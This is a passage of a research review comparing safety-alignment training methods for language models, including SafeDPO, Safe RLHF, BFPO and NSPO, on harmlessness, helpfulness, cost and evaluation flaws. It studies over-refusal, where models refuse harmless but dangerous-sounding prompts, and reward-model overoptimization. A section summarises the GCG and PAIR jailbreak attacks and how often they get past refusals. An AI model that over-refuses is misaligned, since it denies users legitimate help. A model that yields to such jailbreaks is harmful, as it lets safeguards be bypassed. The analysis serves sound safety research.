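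Among the other methods, P-SACPO was as safe as Safe RLHF and refused less often, and SACPO did slightly better than Safe RLHF on both measures. These differences come from only a few prompts, so they may be due to chance.

### Why SafeDPO refuses more

SafeDPO's theory doesn't predict these refusals. Its ideal policy ranks safe responses by helpfulness alone, so it should rank an explanation of how to win a video game above a refusal.

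Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict constraint, which may make the model cautious when a harmless prompt resembles an unsafe one. On their conference poster, they describe this as strict safety "at the cost of conservativeness". The constraint applies to unsafe responses, not alarming words, so if it causes over-refusal, it must do so through what the model learns from a limited set of examples.

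One likely cause of unnecessary refusals is that a network can't learn a separate rule for every prompt. Many training prompts ask for something harmful, and the safe response often declines, so a model can fit those pairs by declining whenever a prompt mentions killing or weapons. All the methods share this problem, though, so it doesn't explain why SafeDPO refuses almost four times as often as Safe RLHF.

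The safety margin may explain the difference. It keeps training steps large on pairs with an unsafe response, but doesn't apply when both responses are safe. Training therefore does much more to push the model away from unsafe responses than to teach it which safe response is more helpful. Safe RLHF has no such imbalance once the average cost meets the limit, because λ falls and the reward counts for more.

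SafeDPO may also be at a more cautious point on the same trade-off. Safe RLHF might refuse just as often if a stricter limit brought it close to 100% harmless. Testing SafeDPO with no margin and Safe RLHF with several limits on XSTest would help separate these explanations.

Better data might reduce the refusals without changing the loss. If the training set included more harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with a useful answer and a refusal for each, both responses would be safe, so SafeDPO would keep the label favouring the answer. Hounie and colleagues propose a supervised training method that limits refusals directly by capping their probability on each safe training prompt.

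### BFPO compared with Beaver and Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues compared their BFPO model with two well-known models trained by reinforcement learning, Beaver (the product of Safe RLHF's three rounds) and Llama 2 (Meta's assistant). They measured helpfulness by the score on AlpacaEval and safety by an average over two kinds of test.

| Model | Rounds of training | AlpacaEval | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
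| Beaver | 3 | 1.00 | 71.80 |
| Llama 2 | 6 | 7.60 | 73.80 |
| BFPO | 1 | 13.33 | 77.16 |

BFPO leads in both columns, but it started from Mistral-7B, a newer and stronger base model than Beaver's. Mistral-7B trained with DPO on helpfulness data alone already scored 10.99 on AlpacaEval, so most of BFPO's lead in helpfulness can be achieved without BFPO.

The safety average has a similar problem, because only half of it measures whether a model avoids writing harmful text. The other half measures whether the model can recognise bias, toxicity and unethical behaviour, which probably depends more on the base model's knowledge than on safety training. In the main experiment, Mistral's recognition score stayed between 56% and 59% across six training methods, while its share of harmless responses ranged from 40% to 97%. If Beaver scored 50% on recognition, for example, its average of 71.80 would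 mean 93.6% of its responses were harmless, almost the same as BFPO's 95.24%.

BFPO's lower cost is more convincing, but it depends partly on earlier spending. Zhang and colleagues ran one round of training and recruited nobody to attack the model or label its answers. However, their 30,000 safety pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built from that kind of work, which the Peking University researchers behind Safe RLHF had already paid for. The results are still useful because they show that developers can reuse such labels on a new model at low cost.

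### Newer models that are already fairly safe

Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers about half the time, so almost any safety training would have improved it. Current developers usually start from models that already refuse most dangerous requests. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine training methods on two such models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It used seven safety benchmarks and seven benchmarks of general ability. For most of the methods, the table gives the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general ability.

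| Training | Llama-3: harmful | Llama-3: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5: harmful | Qwen2.5: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 96.2% | 13.8% | 94.4% |
| DPO on safety | 5.7% | 93.6% | 18.3% | 94.5% |
| DPO on both aims | 15.6% | 93.9% | 18.7% | 93.6% |
| Safe RLHF | 41.3% | 52.6% | 32.3% | 57.0% |
| PECAN | 8.8% | 88.5% | 18.5% | 94.4% |
| MoCAN | 6.8% | 95.7% | 17.8% | 95.3% |
| BFPO | 4.2% | 97.2% | 11.3% | 95.2% |
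| NSPO | 0.2% | 93.2% | 0.5% | 94.3% |

Safe RLHF made both models considerably worse. It also reduced Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75% to 52%, and Qwen2.5's score on the harder MATH benchmark from 75% to 45%. If the models already met the cost limit, the constraint would not have stopped them from becoming more harmful until they reached it. This might explain the extra harmful answers, but not the decline in mathematics and ordinary conversation. More likely, the training recipe suited these models poorly. Niu and colleagues ran the baselines from their official scripts, and Dai and colleagues had developed Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model. The result is therefore stronger evidence against reusing the recipe unchanged than against constraints in general.

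BFPO did best among the methods covered in earlier sections, reducing harmful answers on both models with no loss on AlpacaEval. Its training data included general instructions as well as safety examples, which may be why it preserved general ability. Training Qwen2.5 with PECAN, MoCAN or DPO on safety gave slightly worse HarmBench results than no further training.

The last row is the method that Niu and colleagues propose, null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO). It puts the constraint on damage to general ability instead of on harm. The researchers pass 1,000 ordinary examples (common-sense questions, mathematics and code) through the model and record the inputs K to each layer, whose weights are W. They then adjust every safety update Δ so that ΔK is approximately zero. Since

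(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK ≈ WK

the layer gives almost the same output as before on those examples, while its output on dangerous prompts can still change.

NSPO replaces the KL penalty with an adjustment to the reinforcement learning algorithm. When the same algorithm was tested without the adjustment, removing the penalty produced a safe model with weaker general ability, and restoring it produced a less safe model with stronger general ability. NSPO mostly avoided both problems. But its reward came only from a safety classifier, which doesn't reward a useful answer more than a refusal, and none of the 14 benchmarks was designed to measure over-refusal. Its high AlpacaEval scores show that the model doesn't refuse indiscriminately, but it may still refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

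Fewer experiments have compared fixed-weight methods with constrained ones. In tests of MORA, which rewrites prompts to combine two purposes, Huang and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of DPO models on Llama-3 gave 60% harmless answers and a 67% helpfulness win rate, compared with 69% and 75% for MODPO. The choice of data mattered at least as much as the choice of method. In another experiment, which added truthfulness as a third aim, switching the helpfulness and truthfulness data from UltraFeedback to HelpSteer2 raised MODPO's share of harmless answers from 56% to 71% on Llama-3 and from 58% to 71% on Mistral. Neither experiment included a constrained reinforcement learning method.

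*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compares general preference methods on factual accuracy, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity. PPO and DPO did best on safety, and DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, but no method was best on every measure. Wachi and colleagues similarly found that KTO worked much less well than DPO in the safety stage of SACPO.

### Attacks on trained models

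Models can refuse plainly harmful requests more easily than disguised ones. Zhao and colleagues, who developed Balanced DPO, measured the share of safe responses that SafeDPO and ordinary DPO produced under direct requests and two kinds of attack. GCG adds a string of text that an algorithm has optimised to stop the model from refusing. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target complies.

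| Model | Training | Direct requests | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | DPO | 84.0% | 93.5% | 76% |
| Qwen2-7B | SafeDPO | 86.5% | 90.9% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 70.3% | 65.3% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | SafeDPO | 72.2% | 46.7% | 78% |
| Vicuna-7B | DPO | 78.9% | 90.5% | 56% |
| Vicuna-7B | SafeDPO | 80.5% | 79.2% | 52% |

The comparison nearly isolates the effect of SafeDPO's margin. For unsafe prompts, Zhao and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser, so ordinary DPO and SafeDPO learned from much the same labels. The margin made all three models slightly safer on direct requests but less resistant to GCG. Both methods reduced Mistral's resistance to GCG from its level before this training, when it gave safe responses to 77% of the GCG prompts. The PAIR results are mixed, and with only 50 requests per model, a single response changes the rate by 2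 percentage points.

One explanation is that the margin strengthens the model's reaction to the wording of dangerous requests, and a string of unfamiliar text can disrupt that reaction. The same reaction would also make the model refuse safe requests with similar wording, but Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so they couldn't check for this over-refusal. The margin had little effect on general ability, with SafeDPO and DPO scoring within 1.4 percentage points of each other on all four general benchmarks for every model.

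*Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) tests SafeDPO on looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. An attack that fails with one number of passes may work with another. Average attack success rates on the SafeDPO models ranged from 40% to 85% across six test conditions. The models are small (1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters) and have an unusual design, so these results may not apply to other models, but they are much worse than the 100% harmless answers on XSTest.

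SafeDPO's results also vary on ordinary dangerous prompts. Hounie and colleagues trained SafeDPO models that gave harmless answers less than half the time. They evaluated these models with the same test set and cost model as the original experiments, but used a different starting model and different training data. SafeDPO may depend on first fine-tuning the model on answers from the safety dataset, as Kim and colleagues did.

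### What the judges reward

Almost all these comparisons rely on automated judges, and some of the judges are connected to the training. For example, Kim and colleagues found overoptimization in Safe RLHF. Under a reward model like the one used to train it, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness, compared with 1.3 for SafeDPO. Under a reward model from a later stage of the same project, it scored 4.2, compared with 4.6 for SafeDPO. Even the later model isn't fully independent, because the Safe RLHF project also produced the data used to train SafeDPO. Labelling habits shared by the judge and the training data could favour every method that learned from those labels.

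The same problem affects a comparison between SACPO and Certifiable Safe RLHF. On 1,172 prompts, Pandit and colleagues counted 922 safe responses from SACPO and 919 from their own method. They call their method substantially more helpful because its average reward, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 and SACPO's was 0.43. The reward model came from Safe RLHF. SACPO never trains against a reward model, so this measure may favour methods that do.

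General-purpose judges such as GPT-4 tend to treat safe answers as helpful. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the model trained only for helpfulness at 4.32 out of 10, barely above the untreated model, and that of SafeDPO at 8.14. Human raters, told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, found the untreated model far more helpful than SafeDPO. In one example, a user wanted to insult a "frenemy" without the person noticing. The model trained for helpfulness suggested insults and scored 4, 7 and 2 for helpfulness under three sets of instructions to GPT-4. SafeDPO advised against insults and scored 8 each time.

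The instructions given to GPT-4 can also mix helpfulness with harmlessness. One prompt for scoring harmlessness required that an answer that was already safe "has to try to bring more helpful information". Safe RLHF's win rate for helpfulness against the untreated model also varied with the wording, from 68% to 86% across the three sets of instructions GPT-4 received.

To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare helpfulness only where both answers were safe. SafeDPO beat Safe RLHF in 60% of these comparisons, SACPO in 74%, and the model trained only for helpfulness in 62%. The last result suggests that GPT-5.1 may still have rated answers higher for being cautious.

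The choice of prompts can hide over-refusal too. *MidPO* (2025) compares MODPO, Safe RLHF and DPO from the same Alpaca-7B model, a fair starting point. But it uses only the harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, one of its three test sets, even though it scores both helpfulness and safety. Refusing harmless requests would therefore not lower a model's score on that set.

### Uneven tuning and small models

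Researchers usually know their own method better than its rivals. Kim and colleagues tried several values of SafeDPO's margin but trained Safe RLHF with its published settings, except for a smaller batch size to avoid running out of memory. They didn't tune the cost limit or how fast λ updates for their starting model. Small batches make the estimates of average cost noisier, which could have contributed to Safe RLHF's variation between runs.

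Their test of MoCAN has a similar limit. The share of harmless answers rose with λ but reached only 50% at λ = 2, the highest value they tried, so the test doesn't show how safe MoCAN can become.

A comparison between baselines is often more trustworthy than one between a baseline and a new method, because the researchers have no stake in which baseline wins. Niu and colleagues found that BFPO did better than PECAN and MoCAN, all three of which were baselines in their study. But they also had little reason to find the best settings for any of them.

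The tests provide little evidence about large models. Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and found between 95.5% and 97.9% of answers harmless, with no clear trend by model size. That is encouraging, but most of the other comparisons used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the strongest current systems are far more capable. A larger model may be better at distinguishing a question about killing in a video game from one about murder, which would reduce over-refusal. It may also give more dangerous help when it fails, which a count of harmful answers wouldn't measure.

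### Memory, time and labels

The methods differ most clearly in what they cost to run. The table leaves out the initial fine-tuning on example answers.

| Method | What developers train | Models in memory while the policy trains | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model, policy | Six | Helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs, safety labels |
| MODPO | Safety scorer, then a policy for each weight | Two, if developers compute safety scores in advance | Helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs |
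| SACPO | Helpful policy, then final policy | Two | Helpfulness data, safety data |
| BFPO | Policy | Two | Helpfulness pairs, safety labels |
| SafeDPO | Policy | Two | Helpfulness pairs, safety labels |

Safe RLHF uses six models: a policy, a reference model, a reward model, a cost model, and separate value models for reward and cost. With 7 billion parameters each and 2 bytes per parameter, six models take up about 84 GB and two take up 28 GB. Training takes more memory for the gradients and other working data of the policy and both value models.

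On a machine with 16 A100 graphics processors, SafeDPO trained in 23 minutes. Safe RLHF took 37 minutes to train its reward and cost models and more than 9 hours to train the policy, a total about 25 times as long as SafeDPO's. Safe RLHF spent most of that time generating and scoring new responses during reinforcement learning. The ratio depends on the software and settings. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, weighted reinforcement learning took only about 3.5 times as long as MODPO.

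Newer reinforcement learning algorithms reduce the difference in memory use. Niu and colleagues used GRPO, which needs no value model. On Llama-3, each step took 108 seconds with a KL penalty and 81 without one, while NSPO took 85. All three versions used about 70 GB.

Tuning can take more resources than a single training run. SafeDPO adds only one setting to ordinary DPO, its margin, while Safe RLHF needs a cost limit, a starting value and learning rate for λ, and separate settings for its reward, cost and value models. But a developer who wants to change the balance between helpfulness and safety has few options with SafeDPO, because its ideal policy is the same for every margin. With Safe RLHF, the developer can keep the reward and cost models and train again under a different cost limit. With P-SACPO, the developer only has to average two finished models in different proportions.
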